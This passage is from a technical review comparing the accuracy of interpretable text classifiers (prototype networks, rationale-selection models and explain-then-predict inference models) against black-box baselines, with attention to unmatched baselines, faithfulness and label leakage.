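| Yelp | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90.3% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 86.9% | 87.7% | 78.5% |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% |
| Steam (video games) | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 86.4% | 84.4% |

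Fine-tuned ProtoryNet is 0.5 to 3.1 points less accurate than DistilBERT (1.9 on average). It makes about 15% more errors than DistilBERT on Yelp and 69% more on Steam. But it is 0.4 to 6.0 points more accurate than the LSTM, so someone who compared it only with the LSTM could have concluded that interpretability improves accuracy.

Both figures compare ProtoryNet with models that differ from it in more than the prototypes. The LSTM started with pretrained word vectors but had no pretrained encoder, so ProtoryNet's lead over it probably comes from the encoder rather than the prototypes. DistilBERT is a fairer baseline because it is also pretrained, but it is a different and much smaller network. A matched baseline would pass the same sentence vectors directly to the LSTM, without the prototypes.

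The paper's closest thing to a matched comparison is a version that keeps all the similarities for each sentence instead of only the highest. This version was 0.2 to 1.5 points more accurate, averaging about 0.75. The gap measures the accuracy lost by limiting each sentence to one prototype, but not the accuracy lost by using a prototype layer at all.

Hong and colleagues write that both versions of ProtoryNet outperform the LSTM, ProSeNet and the bag of words, but their table supports this only for the fine-tuned version. With a frozen encoder, ProtoryNet beats the LSTM on Amazon and Steam, ties on IMDB and hotels, and loses by 1.1 points on Yelp and 10.6 on Rotten Tomatoes. It is also less accurate than the bag of words on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Hong and colleagues attribute the Rotten Tomatoes result to short texts, since two thirds of those reviews have fewer than 25 words. But frozen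 ProtoryNet also trails ProSeNet on the longer Rotten Tomatoes reviews, with an accuracy of 80.9% against 85.9%.

### What the final LSTM contributes

ProtoryNet's explanation of a label is a list of matched prototypes and their sentiment scores, but the LSTM that turns the matches into a label is opaque. Hong and colleagues tested whether a readable model, either logistic regression or a decision tree, could replace the LSTM.

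Accuracy fell on every dataset. On IMDB, logistic regression reached 85.9% and the decision tree 83.6%, compared with 91.4% for the full model. Even the better of the two on each dataset lost between 3.9 points (Yelp) and 10.9 points (Steam). On IMDB and Steam, both replacements were less accurate than the bag-of-words model.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is necessary because it matters where in a review each sentiment appears, but their experiment can't establish this. The replacements also had access to the order, since they had a separate input for each position. They received less information than the LSTM, however, because their inputs were only the matched prototypes' sentiment scores for the first ten sentences, without the prototypes' identities or the exact similarities. The LSTM's own contribution could therefore be much smaller than 4 to 11 points.

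The combined loss still matters to anyone who relies on the explanation, because following the sentiment scores through the first ten sentences shows only part of what makes the model accurate. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from information leaking through the exact similarity values, as in ProSeNet.

### One passage per prototype

*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) introduced ProtoLens, which ends in a logistic regression instead of an LSTM. It also matches phrases rather than whole sentences, because a single sentence can praise a film's visuals and criticize its plot.

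1. It cuts the text into short runs of words and computes the similarity of each run to the prototype. Runs of five words worked best.
2. A small network fits a set of bell curves to these similarities along the text. The center of the most heavily weighted curve becomes the middle of the selected passage, and its width determines the passage's length.
3. The encoder turns the passage into a vector, and the model computes the cosine similarity between this vector and the prototype.

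The logistic regression then multiplies each prototype's similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. In a positive review of the film *Welcome to Collinwood*, one prototype selects the phrase "highly entertaining flick", with a similarity of 0.71 and a weight of 0.99. Another selects the praise for the actors, with a similarity of 0.73 and a weight of 0.93. A reader can check this addition, which isn't possible with ProtoryNet's LSTM.

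To make the prototypes readable, training moves each one towards the average of its three nearest sentences from a pool of typical training sentences. The model uses the learned prototype vector, and the explanation shows the three sentences.

Readability again depends on the number of prototypes. Wei and Zhu print the ten prototypes of an IMDB model, but accuracy with ten prototypes was 88.4%, less than a percentage point above the bag of words. Their main IMDB result, 90.3%, required 40 prototypes.

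### How the baseline decides the verdict

Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beats every baseline, including the black-box pretrained transformer MPNet, on all five of their datasets. Hong and colleagues tested their own model on the same five datasets and reported that it performed worse than a black box. The next table combines the two sets of results.

| Model | Source | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp | Hotels | Steam |
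|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Hong and colleagues | 93.1% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| ProtoryNet, fine-tuned | Hong and colleagues | 91.4% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 92.4% |
| ProtoLens | Wei and Zhu | 90.3% | 93.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| MPNet | Wei and Zhu | 84.6% | 89.9% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| ProtoryNet, frozen | both | 87.1% | 89.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Bag of words | both | 87.7% | 83.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 84.4% |

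ProtoLens scores 0.2 to 5.7 points higher than MPNet (2.5 on average) and 0.3 to 2.8 points lower than DistilBERT (1.5 on average). Its scores are the same in both comparisons, so whether interpretability appears to raise or lower accuracy depends only on the choice of black-box model.

ProtoLens's 5.7-point lead over MPNet on IMDB is not evidence that prototypes help, even though ProtoLens uses MPNet as its encoder, because the baseline's score is implausibly low. At 84.6%, MPNet is 3.1 points below a classifier that uses word counts. *ProtoSiTex* (2025), another prototype classifier paper, reports IMDB accuracies of 92.3% for DistilBERT and 95.1% for ELECTRA. Even a Bi-LSTM with ordinary word vectors reached 86.2% there. MPNet's encoder was probably frozen, or its training went badly.

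The comparison also depends on the version of ProtoryNet. Wei and Zhu evidently copied their scores for ProtoryNet, ProSeNet and the bag of words from Hong and colleagues, since the numbers match to the last digit, and they used the frozen version of ProtoryNet. ProtoLens beats the fine-tuned version on Amazon, hotels and Steam, ties with it on Yelp and loses to it by 1.1 points on IMDB. The lead on hotels is 0.2 points, which would be about two reviews if a fifth of that dataset's 4,508 reviews served as the test set.

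Comparing copied scores with new ones also requires identical test data. The IMDB and Yelp test sets are fixed, and both papers give the same sizes for them. For the Amazon, hotel and Steam reviews, Hong and colleagues drew random samples from larger collections. Wei and Zhu describe samples of the same size, but unless they used the same samples, the two sets of models classified different reviews.

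Wei and Zhu's appendix shows ten prototypes for the Amazon model, with the training sentences closest to each, and all of these sentences come from reviews of restaurants and bars. They include a complaint about slow service in a nearly empty restaurant and praise for the drinks. Either the figure has the wrong label or the "Amazon" model was trained on restaurant reviews. If the model was trained on restaurant reviews, ProtoLens's 93.7% would not be comparable with any other score in the Amazon column, where it has its largest lead over fine-tuned ProtoryNet.

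The revised paper, *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025), keeps these scores and still omits both DistilBERT and fine-tuned ProtoryNet. It adds two datasets, one of consumer complaints, on which ProtoLens reaches 94.5% and MPNet 93.3%, and DBPedia, which involves sorting encyclopedia entries by topic. ProtoLens reaches 99.5% on DBPedia, but the bag of words reaches 99.3%. The paper also adds a language model, Llama-3-8b, which classifies from an instruction alone and gets 81.3% on IMDB. All twelve prompted models in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* scored at least ten points higher, so this baseline is weak too. In *Fine-Grained Prototype-Based Interpretability for Operational Text Classification*, another paper on ProtoLens, Wei, Pan and Zhu make the more cautious claim of "matching or exceeding competitive baselines".

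Other prototype papers make similar claims. *GAProtoNet* (2024), which combines prototypes with graph attention, reports higher accuracy than black-box architectures. The gain may be real, since restricting a network can keep it from fitting noise in its training data, but a poorly trained baseline could produce the same result. A quick check is to compare the baseline's score with the scores other papers report for the same network.

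The gap to the best available model is larger than any of these differences. On IMDB, fine-tuned ProtoryNet scores about 5 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's result in Valdes Gonzalez's test, and ProtoLens scores about 6 points below it. ProtoLens therefore makes almost three times as many errors as Claude.

### The same encoder with and without prototypes

Some papers put a prototype layer on a transformer and compare its accuracy with that of the same transformer with an ordinary output layer. This comes closer to measuring the difference in accuracy due to the prototype layer alone.

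*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses BART-large, a pretrained transformer, to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. It has 19 prototypes for propaganda but only one "negative" prototype for everything else, because sentences without propaganda have no feature of their own to match. Training brings the prototypes and the sentence representations closer together by adjusting each in turn.

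Das and colleagues measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and then averages the two classes' scores. ProtoTEx and plain BART-large both scored 0.75, and BERT-large scored 0.73. Because these scores are rounded to two decimals, the unrounded scores of ProtoTEx and BART-large could differ by up to about 0.01 in either direction.

A simpler version of Das and colleagues' model, without the negative prototype and the alternating training, scored only 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the full model. Another version, which lacked a step that normalizes the distances, scored 0.69. Had they stopped at the simpler version, they would have measured a loss of 13 points with the same encoder and data. A matched gap therefore depends on the particular design and the work that went into it, and a large gap may only mean that nobody has found a better design yet.

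The normalization also made the explanations more useful. Without it, the five nearest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes came to only 17 different sentences in total, so most prototypes showed the reader the same few examples. Normalization raised the number of different sentences to 88.

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) is a broader study, with five encoders and seven tasks. Its model weights the words of a text by attention, compares the result with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The table shows how accuracy changed relative to the same encoder with an ordinary output layer. It omits WNLI, a two-label task on which all models scored between 46% and 57%.

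| Task | Encoders | Change with prototypes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 5 | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| SST-5, sentiment with five labels | 4 | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| RTE, inference, small dataset | 5 | +1.7 to +6.1 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 5 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| MNLI, inference, large dataset | 5 | −0.9 to −0.1 |

These results are mixed, though Xie and colleagues take them as proof that there is no trade-off between interpretability and performance. All five encoders lost accuracy on MNLI, and four of the five did on QNLI. The large gains are on RTE, whose usual validation set has only 277 pairs, so accuracy on it has a standard error of more than two points.

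Tuning was also unequal. The baseline scores, except on WNLI, come from earlier publications. Proto-lm's scores are for the best settings that Xie and colleagues found for each task, after a search that included seven values for the number of prototypes. Luck in that search could explain the few tenths of a point that the prototypes added on SST-2.

Proto-lm also needs many prototypes. With RoBERTa-large as the encoder, accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000, then levelled off. RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so here too the similarities to the prototypes can preserve nearly everything in the encoder's vector, and it is unsurprising that little accuracy is lost. A thousand prototypes are also far too many for anyone to review.

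A later experiment suggests that the 2023 scores are a best case. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included all three Proto-lm authors, reports a new test of the model. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy was 92.3% on SST-2 instead of 96.5%, 87.8% on QNLI instead of 94.6%, and 62.1% on RTE instead of 88.6%. The new scores are 4.1, 6.9 and 24.5 points below the black-box scores that Xie and colleagues had used. Less tuning is a likely reason, although the setup may have differed in other ways.

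### When the examples shown are not the ones used

The main purpose of Koulogeorge and colleagues was to test faithfulness, and they found that ProtoTEx and Proto-lm fall short in two ways.

Both models explain a prediction by showing the prototypes closest to the input, but a prototype's contribution to the label is its similarity multiplied by its weight. A distant prototype with a large weight can therefore determine the label without appearing in the explanation. The weights can also be negative, so a prototype may support one label by counting against another.

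The other problem is that ProtoTEx and Proto-lm, unlike ProSeNet, keep each prototype's learned vector and display the nearest training text, which plays no part in the computation. Koulogeorge and colleagues found a nonzero distance between the learned vector and the displayed text for every prototype in both models.

As a remedy, Koulogeorge and colleagues rank prototypes by contribution, require positive weights and, after training, replace each prototype with the nearest training example. ProSeNet already had the last two features. They conclude that the remedy does not compromise performance. That holds on average for Proto-lm, which gained 0.7 points, and ProtoPatient, a prototype classifier for clinical notes, which gained 0.6, but ProtoTEx lost about 3 points, mostly on two tasks.

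| ProtoTEx encoder | QNLI, before and after | RTE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.3% → 82.0% | 66.7% → 53.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.3% → 83.5% | 60.0% → 52.7% |
| BART-large | 93.2% → 88.9% | 77.6% → 63.1% |
| ELECTRA | 92.2% → 92.3% | 73.2% → 72.2% |
| Llama-2-7b | 93.6% → 93.5% | 81.0% → 81.3% |

RTE has two labels, so 53% accuracy is little better than guessing. With BERT, RoBERTa and BART as encoders, much of ProtoTEx's accuracy on these tasks depended on prototypes or weights that the remedy excludes. ProtoTEx's equal score on propaganda may have depended on them too, but Koulogeorge and colleagues did not repeat that test.

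On SST-2, the remedy changed ProtoTEx's accuracy by no more than 1.7 points with any encoder. Proto-lm showed a similar split between tasks, with small gains on sentiment and small losses on MNLI and QNLI. One possible reason is that a review resembles other reviews with the same opinion, while the label of an inference pair depends on how its two sentences relate, so two pairs on the same subject and in nearly the same words can have opposite labels.

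## Classifiers that read only a selected part of the input

Prototype classifiers read the whole input and restrict what the network does with it afterwards, whereas selection classifiers restrict the input itself. A selector network chooses part of the text, called the rationale, and a predictor network computes the label from that part alone. The predictor can be any black box, because it never receives the discarded words. The loss in accuracy depends on whether a short passage contains enough evidence for the label and whether the selector learns to find it.

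### How the selector learns

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the neural version of this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their training data had labels but no marked passages, so they had to train the two networks together.

1. The selector, a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions, computes a probability of keeping each word.
2. It draws a mask z from these probabilities, with z_t = 1 if it keeps word t and 0 if it drops it.
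3. The predictor receives only the kept words and computes a prediction.

Training minimizes the average of this cost over the masks that the selector might draw:

cost(z) = (prediction error)² + λ₁·Σ z_t + λ₂·Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The second term counts the kept words. The third counts switches between keeping and dropping, so it penalises scattered words more than a phrase of the same length. In the review "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy", ignoring punctuation, keeping "drags" and "a joy" gives three words and three switches, while keeping "are a joy" gives three words and one switch. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they evaluated their passages, which makes the penalties 9λ₁ and 5λ₁. The scattered selection has the lower total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 4λ₁. Without any penalties, the selector could keep every word, and the model would be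 an ordinary black box.

"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" (Lei et al., 2016) mainly tests its model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The ratings are numbers, so the paper reports squared error instead of accuracy. When the selector kept only a few words, the error was close to that of a network that read the full text. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% when words were picked by attention weight.

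A second experiment tested finding similar questions in a technical forum. Mean average precision was 53.0% with the full body of each question and 55.6% with a third of the words. The gain may have come from the titles rather than from reading less, because the selector could also choose words from the question's title, and titles alone scored 60.0%.

### Why a 0/1 mask is hard to train

Networks normally learn through small changes to their weights that each lower the loss slightly. A mask interferes with this because raising the probability of keeping a word from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the drawn mask, and therefore the loss, unchanged. When a word does switch between kept and dropped, the loss jumps. The average loss over all masks changes smoothly, but computing it directly for a 145-word beer review would require evaluating 2¹⁴⁵ masks, more than 10⁴³.

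Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It draws a few masks and estimates the gradient for the selector's weights θ as the average of

cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

Gradient descent with this estimate makes high-loss masks less likely. The estimate is noisy because a single loss value for the whole mask doesn't show which of the kept words helped.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the 0/1 draw with one that responds smoothly to the selector's weights. For each word, their model draws a number between 0 and 1, rescales it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. Values in between remain fractions, so the selector can be trained with ordinary gradients. The expected number of kept words has an exact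 formula, so researchers can set a target such as 40% of the text. Later work often uses a similar relaxation called Gumbel-softmax, as in the standard set-up that *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes.

Bastings and colleagues compared the two training methods on the five-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A Bi-LSTM that read the full text reached 47.4% accuracy. The relaxed model reached 45.8% and the REINFORCE model 42.2%, each reading about 40% of the text. The relaxed method recovered 3.6 of the 5.2 points that the REINFORCE model lost, so reading less accounts for at most 1.6 points, and a better training method might shrink that further.

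In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so it makes little sense to select a passage from each separately. Bastings and colleagues instead restricted which words of the premise the model could compare with which words of the hypothesis, though the model still read every word. With only 8.5% of the possible links active, accuracy on SNLI was 85.5%, against 86.5% for the same model without the restriction. The one-point gap amounts to 7% more errors.

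### Training the two networks separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided both REINFORCE and relaxation. Their method, FRESH, has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts.
2. Score the importance of each word to that classifier, using attention weights or gradients. Keep either the k highest-scoring words or the k-word stretch with the highest total.
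3. Train a second BERT classifier on the kept text only.

The importance scores don't have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because its label isn't used in the final prediction. The second classifier makes that prediction from the kept text alone.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with full-text BERT and with their own BERT version of Lei and colleagues' joint training. The table gives macro F1 for the best variant of each method, with the lowest and highest scores across random seeds in brackets.

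| Dataset | Words kept, on average | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of sentences | 3 of 17 | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) |
| AGNews, topics of news items | 6 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) |
| Evidence Inference, results of medical trials | 35 of 349 | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) |
| Movies, sentiment of film reviews | 218 of 728 | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) |
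| MultiRC, answers to questions on a passage | 59 of 297 | 0.68 | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |

Much of the pattern follows from the number of words kept. On SST, 20% of a sentence is about three words, which may not be enough for both "not" and the phrase it negates, and errors nearly double, from about 10 to 19 per hundred. On film reviews, 30% is over 200 words, and the one-point gap could easily be due to chance with 200 test reviews. The 30% allowance is generous, since people in a test by Jain and colleagues labelled 84% of reviews correctly when shown only a randomly placed stretch of that length.

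The loss in accuracy depends on the task as well as on length. On AGNews, classifiers that read only six words of each item lose just two or three points, probably because almost any name or technical term in a news item indicates its topic. On MultiRC, the black-box model scores only 0.68, so there is little accuracy to lose.

The spread across seeds helps show how much of the drop in score comes from reading fewer words and how much from unstable training. On SST, joint training averaged 0.74, but its best seed reached 0.84, higher than any FRESH run. A classifier that reads only three words can therefore score about 0.84, so the restriction accounts for roughly 6 of the 16 points that joint training lost. The rest comes from failed runs, including one that scored 0.47, no better than guessing. The score also depends on how the words are chosen, as FRESH reached 0.81 on SST when it ranked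 words by attention but at most 0.70 when it used gradients.

On Evidence Inference, the best jointly trained run (0.56) scored below the worst run of the best FRESH variant (0.59), so unlucky random seeds don't explain the difference. The joint models tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut their selections to the fixed length at test time. This may have lowered the joint models' scores, because a predictor trained on long passages may do badly on short ones.

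On SST, FRESH scores about 9 points below its matched BERT baseline and about 16 points below the best available encoders.

### A single sentence as evidence

The model in *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) selects whole sentences. It runs BERT on each sentence of a document separately, together with the claim or question, and produces a label and a confidence score for each. The final label is the one with the highest confidence score. Training requires no sampling. It weights each sentence's loss in proportion to its confidence score, so the model learns to give high confidence scores to sentences that lead to the correct label.

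They tested it on three datasets from *ERASER*, including FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim. The table gives macro F1 averaged over three seeds. The last column gives scores for the two-step system of DeYoung and colleagues, in which one BERT, trained on human-marked evidence, picks a sentence and another classifies it.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | One sentence, labels only | One sentence, with marked evidence | *ERASER* two-step system |
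|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 87.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 63.3 |
| Movies | 90.1 | 53.3 | 85.6 | 86.0 |

Accuracy on FEVER does not measurably drop. One sentence is enough to settle the claim in nearly 99% of its training examples, so the restriction removes almost no useful information.

The small loss on MultiRC is more surprising, because every question requires at least two sentences to answer. Glockner and colleagues' analysis suggests that the black box, full-text BERT, rarely combines sentences either. It scored 93.3 on the 2,314 test items that three single-sentence models all got right, and 11.8 on the 641 that none of them got right. Both kinds of model seem to rely on shortcuts, such as whether the words of the answer appear in a sentence. A stronger black box that did combine sentences would probably outperform the single-sentence models by more.

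On film reviews, the model trained on labels alone found 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. Reviewers often praise the actors for several sentences before concluding that the film fails, so the model learns to associate clearly positive sentences with the label "negative". The same model scored 85.6 when it was also trained on marked evidence. Reading only one well-chosen sentence therefore lowers the score by about 4.5 points on this task, and failing to find that sentence lowers it by another 32.

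### Labels hidden in the selection

Even when the predictor reads only the selected words, the selector can signal the label through its choice of words. Suppose the selector keeps only "the" when a review is positive and only "a" when it is negative. The predictor soon learns this code, and the pair can be as accurate as a black box that reads the full text. The explanation is true, since the predictor did read only that word, but it is useless because the selector made the decision and nobody can follow how. This problem, called leakage, can make the measured accuracy gap smaller than it would be if the selected words were real evidence for the label.

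Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, call this the dominant selector problem and trace the idea to an analysis by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. A secret code is the extreme case. In a milder one, a selector might decide that a mixed review is negative and then keep only the complaints, which look like convincing evidence even though an equally long passage of praise was available.

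Leakage can also come from human annotators. *ERASER* includes a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators had to highlight at least one word of the premise for entailment and contradiction, but could highlight only the hypothesis for neutral pairs. A highlight with nothing in the premise therefore always means "neutral". If a selector learned to imitate these highlights, the predictor could recognize such pairs from the position of the selected words alone.

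One check is to have people label the selected passages, since people don't know any code the selector and predictor might share. Jain and colleagues' participants, shown FRESH's contiguous passages, correctly labelled 92% of 100 film reviews and 69% of 100 MultiRC items, about as well as the predictor did. The passages therefore contained ordinary evidence for the labels. But this check can't detect one-sided selection, because a person shown only the complaints in a review would also be persuaded by them.

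Researchers have tried several remedies.

- A third network tries to predict the label from the discarded words, and training penalizes the selector whenever it succeeds. The selector then has to include all the evidence, which makes a bare code costly.
- The selector and the predictor share an encoder, so that both rely on similar features of the text.
- Separate selectors argue for each label, as in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), so that a reader can see the praise as well as the complaints.

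FRESH does not train its selector to help the predictor, so training does not encourage the selector to encode the label in its choice of text. The selection can still be one-sided, because the importance scores come from a classifier that has read the whole text. Glockner and colleagues' design guards against such codes more strongly. The same network assigns each sentence its label and confidence without seeing any context, so there is no separate selector to signal a label through its choice.

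### Graded masks on DNA

Fractional masks create another kind of leak, and a study of DNA shows how large it can be. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) started with a transformer that classifies 1,500-letter stretches of DNA by superkingdom (4 classes, such as bacteria or viruses), phylum (55 classes) and genus (1,878 classes). They froze this classifier and trained a second network, the Explainer, to give each six-letter token a mask value between 0 and 1. The masked classifier multiplies each token's vector by its mask value.

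This is a post-hoc explanation, not a model that is interpretable by design. The original classifier learned from unmasked sequences and normally predicts from them. The masked scores measure how much of the relevant information the masks let through. They would measure a loss of accuracy only if someone used the masked version as the classifier.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

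| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.65% |
| Graded masks | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Masks rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.60% | 40.86% |
| Reversed masks (graded) | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |

Graded masks lower accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Few errors existed before for superkingdoms and phyla, so the number of errors there rises by about 70%. The masks also hide little of the input, since about two thirds of their values are above 0.5 and the average is 0.73. Even a value of 0.3 shortens a token's vector without changing its direction, so the classifier can still identify the token.

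When Berman and colleagues rounded the masks, so that the classifier actually lost a third of the tokens, accuracy fell by 23 points for superkingdoms and 45 for phyla. Part of this drop may come from the frozen classifier, which had never learned to handle sequences with gaps. Training a new classifier on the kept parts, as in FRESH's third step, would show how much. Until someone runs that experiment, the small losses with graded masks are not evidence that a DNA classifier can read only two thirds of a sequence with almost no loss of accuracy.

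The masks might also leak the label directly. The Explainer produces a separate mask for each class, and training uses the one for the true class. The paper does not specify whether testing did the same. If it did, the true label determined which mask was used, so the masked accuracies are too high.

### Selection methods since 2025

Brinner and Zarrieß compared several selection models with a standard transformer classifier on the *ERASER* film reviews and on 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, which the classifier sorts by the hypothesis they address.

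| Model | Abstracts (F1) | Film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, full text | 0.776 | 0.965 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.753 | 0.930 |
| The same, with a third network reading the discarded words | 0.703 | 0.955 |
| A2R, with a second predictor reading a graded selection | 0.654 | 0.955 |
| A2R with added noise | 0.618 | 0.950 |
| RTP, Brinner and Zarrieß's own model | 0.777 | 0.975 |

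Every model that predicts from a selection scored below the standard classifier on both datasets. The gap was 1 to 3.5 points on film reviews, a difference of two to seven reviews. On the abstracts it was 2 to 16 points, though the dataset is small and Brinner and Zarrieß note that scores there vary a lot between training runs. Adding the third network to remedy leakage lowered F1 by 5 points on the abstracts but raised it by 2.5 on film reviews.

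RTP loses no accuracy because it classifies from the full text. It produces its word scores alongside the label and doesn't use them to make the prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß present this as an advantage, and for accuracy it is, but readers again have to trust that RTP's highlights match what the classifier used.

For long documents, selection can be necessary because many encoders accept only 512 tokens. MIL-BERT (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) cuts a text into overlapping excerpts, scores each excerpt for every label, and usually takes each label's score from its best excerpt. The table compares MIL-BERT with BERT scores that Cadigan and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark. The first two rows show accuracy, and the last two show micro-F1, which pools all the label decisions.

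| Dataset | Median length in tokens | Excerpt length | MIL-BERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages, 20 topics | 210 | 256 | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Partisan news, two labels | 544 | 256 | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Book summaries, 227 labels | 357 | 256 | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| EU legal acts, 4,271 labels | 544 | 64 | 69.2% | 73.1% |

The newsgroup result is weak evidence about the effect of selection, since more than half of the messages fit into one excerpt. Only the legal acts are much longer than their excerpts, and MIL-BERT loses 3.9 points on them. The comparisons are also not matched, because MIL-BERT uses the larger RoBERTa-large as its encoder, which could hide a loss. The large number of labels may contribute to the loss on the legal acts.

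Cadigan and colleagues propose that selection works when a task has "signal locality", meaning that one or a few passages are enough to decide the label. Their results on collections of celebrities' tweets fit this idea. MIL-BERT beat the best earlier system at predicting gender (macro F1 of 0.78 against 0.73) and occupation (0.55 against 0.52), which a single phrase can suggest, as "my husband" does for gender. It did worse on age (0.57 against 0.62) and degree of fame (0.43 against 0.55), where the evidence is probably spread over many tweets.

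*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting a matched gap for a recent language model. Its selector, a small medical encoder, extracts every sentence that bears on a feature from an expert-chosen list, such as injection equipment at the scene. The selector learned from other models' judgments about those features, not from the overdose labels, so training did not reward it for encoding the label in its selections. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the same language models on whole reports and, separately, on the extracted sentences.

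| Input | Llama-3.1-8B (macro F1) | Qwen3-8B (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Llama lost 3.3 points of accuracy and Qwen lost 0.1. With 927 test reports, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.2 points, so Llama's loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Qwen may have lost less because it made poorer use of the whole report. Gupta and colleagues recommend giving the model both the report and the extracted sentences, which produced the best scores. That version is no longer a selection classifier, because the model can base its prediction on sentences that the explanation leaves out.

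## Inference models that explain or reason before giving a label

In sentiment classification, a few words often settle the label, so highlighting them explains much more than it does in natural language inference. "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but if the sentences are swapped, the label is neutral because the person might be a man. A model that highlights "woman" and "person" gives the same explanation in both cases. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, add that a longer list of highlighted words doesn't show which words the model paired. Researchers have therefore built models that state how the two sentences relate, either in ordinary sentences or as a series of small logical judgments.

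### Explanations in ordinary sentences

Camburu and colleagues had crowd workers explain the labels of all 570,000 sentence pairs in SNLI. In one pair, the premise is that an adult is holding a stick, and the hypothesis is that the adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that these contradict each other because holding a stick requires using one's hands.

They used these explanations to train two kinds of model based on InferSent, a black box in which a Bi-LSTM turns each sentence into a vector and a classifier compares the two vectors. The predict-and-explain model computes the label as InferSent does, then writes an explanation for it. In the explain-then-predict model, one network writes an explanation of the sentence pair, and a second computes the label from that explanation alone. The table gives accuracy averaged over five seeds and the share of explanations in a test-set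 sample that the researchers graded as correct.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.0% | – |
| Predict and explain | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 50% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64% |

Predict-and-explain loses no accuracy, but it doesn't use its explanation to compute the label. When Camburu and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, it got 57% of the labels right. Of the explanations they graded for correctly labelled pairs, only 2% were correct.

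Only explain-then-predict is interpretable by design, and it makes about 15% more errors than InferSent. Most of its errors come from the network that writes the explanations, since the labelling network reached 96.8% accuracy when given explanations written by people. That is higher than any model has scored on the sentence pairs themselves, which is possible because the people writing the explanations already knew the label.

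The wording of an explanation often reveals the label, which allows leakage. For a pair about firefighters leaving a subway station, one explain-then-predict model wrote that the fact that they "are putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. The explanation is garbled, but "doesn't imply" is enough to suggest the correct label, "neutral". Even when the model used attention, about 36% of the graded explanations were wrong, compared with 18% of the labels. The labelling network must therefore often get the right label from a wrong explanation.

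The best black-box models now score about 13 points higher than explain-then-predict models on SNLI. They also beat InferSent, which doesn't generate explanations, by more than 10 points, so most of the gap comes from the older encoder rather than the explanations.

### Natural logic, phrase by phrase

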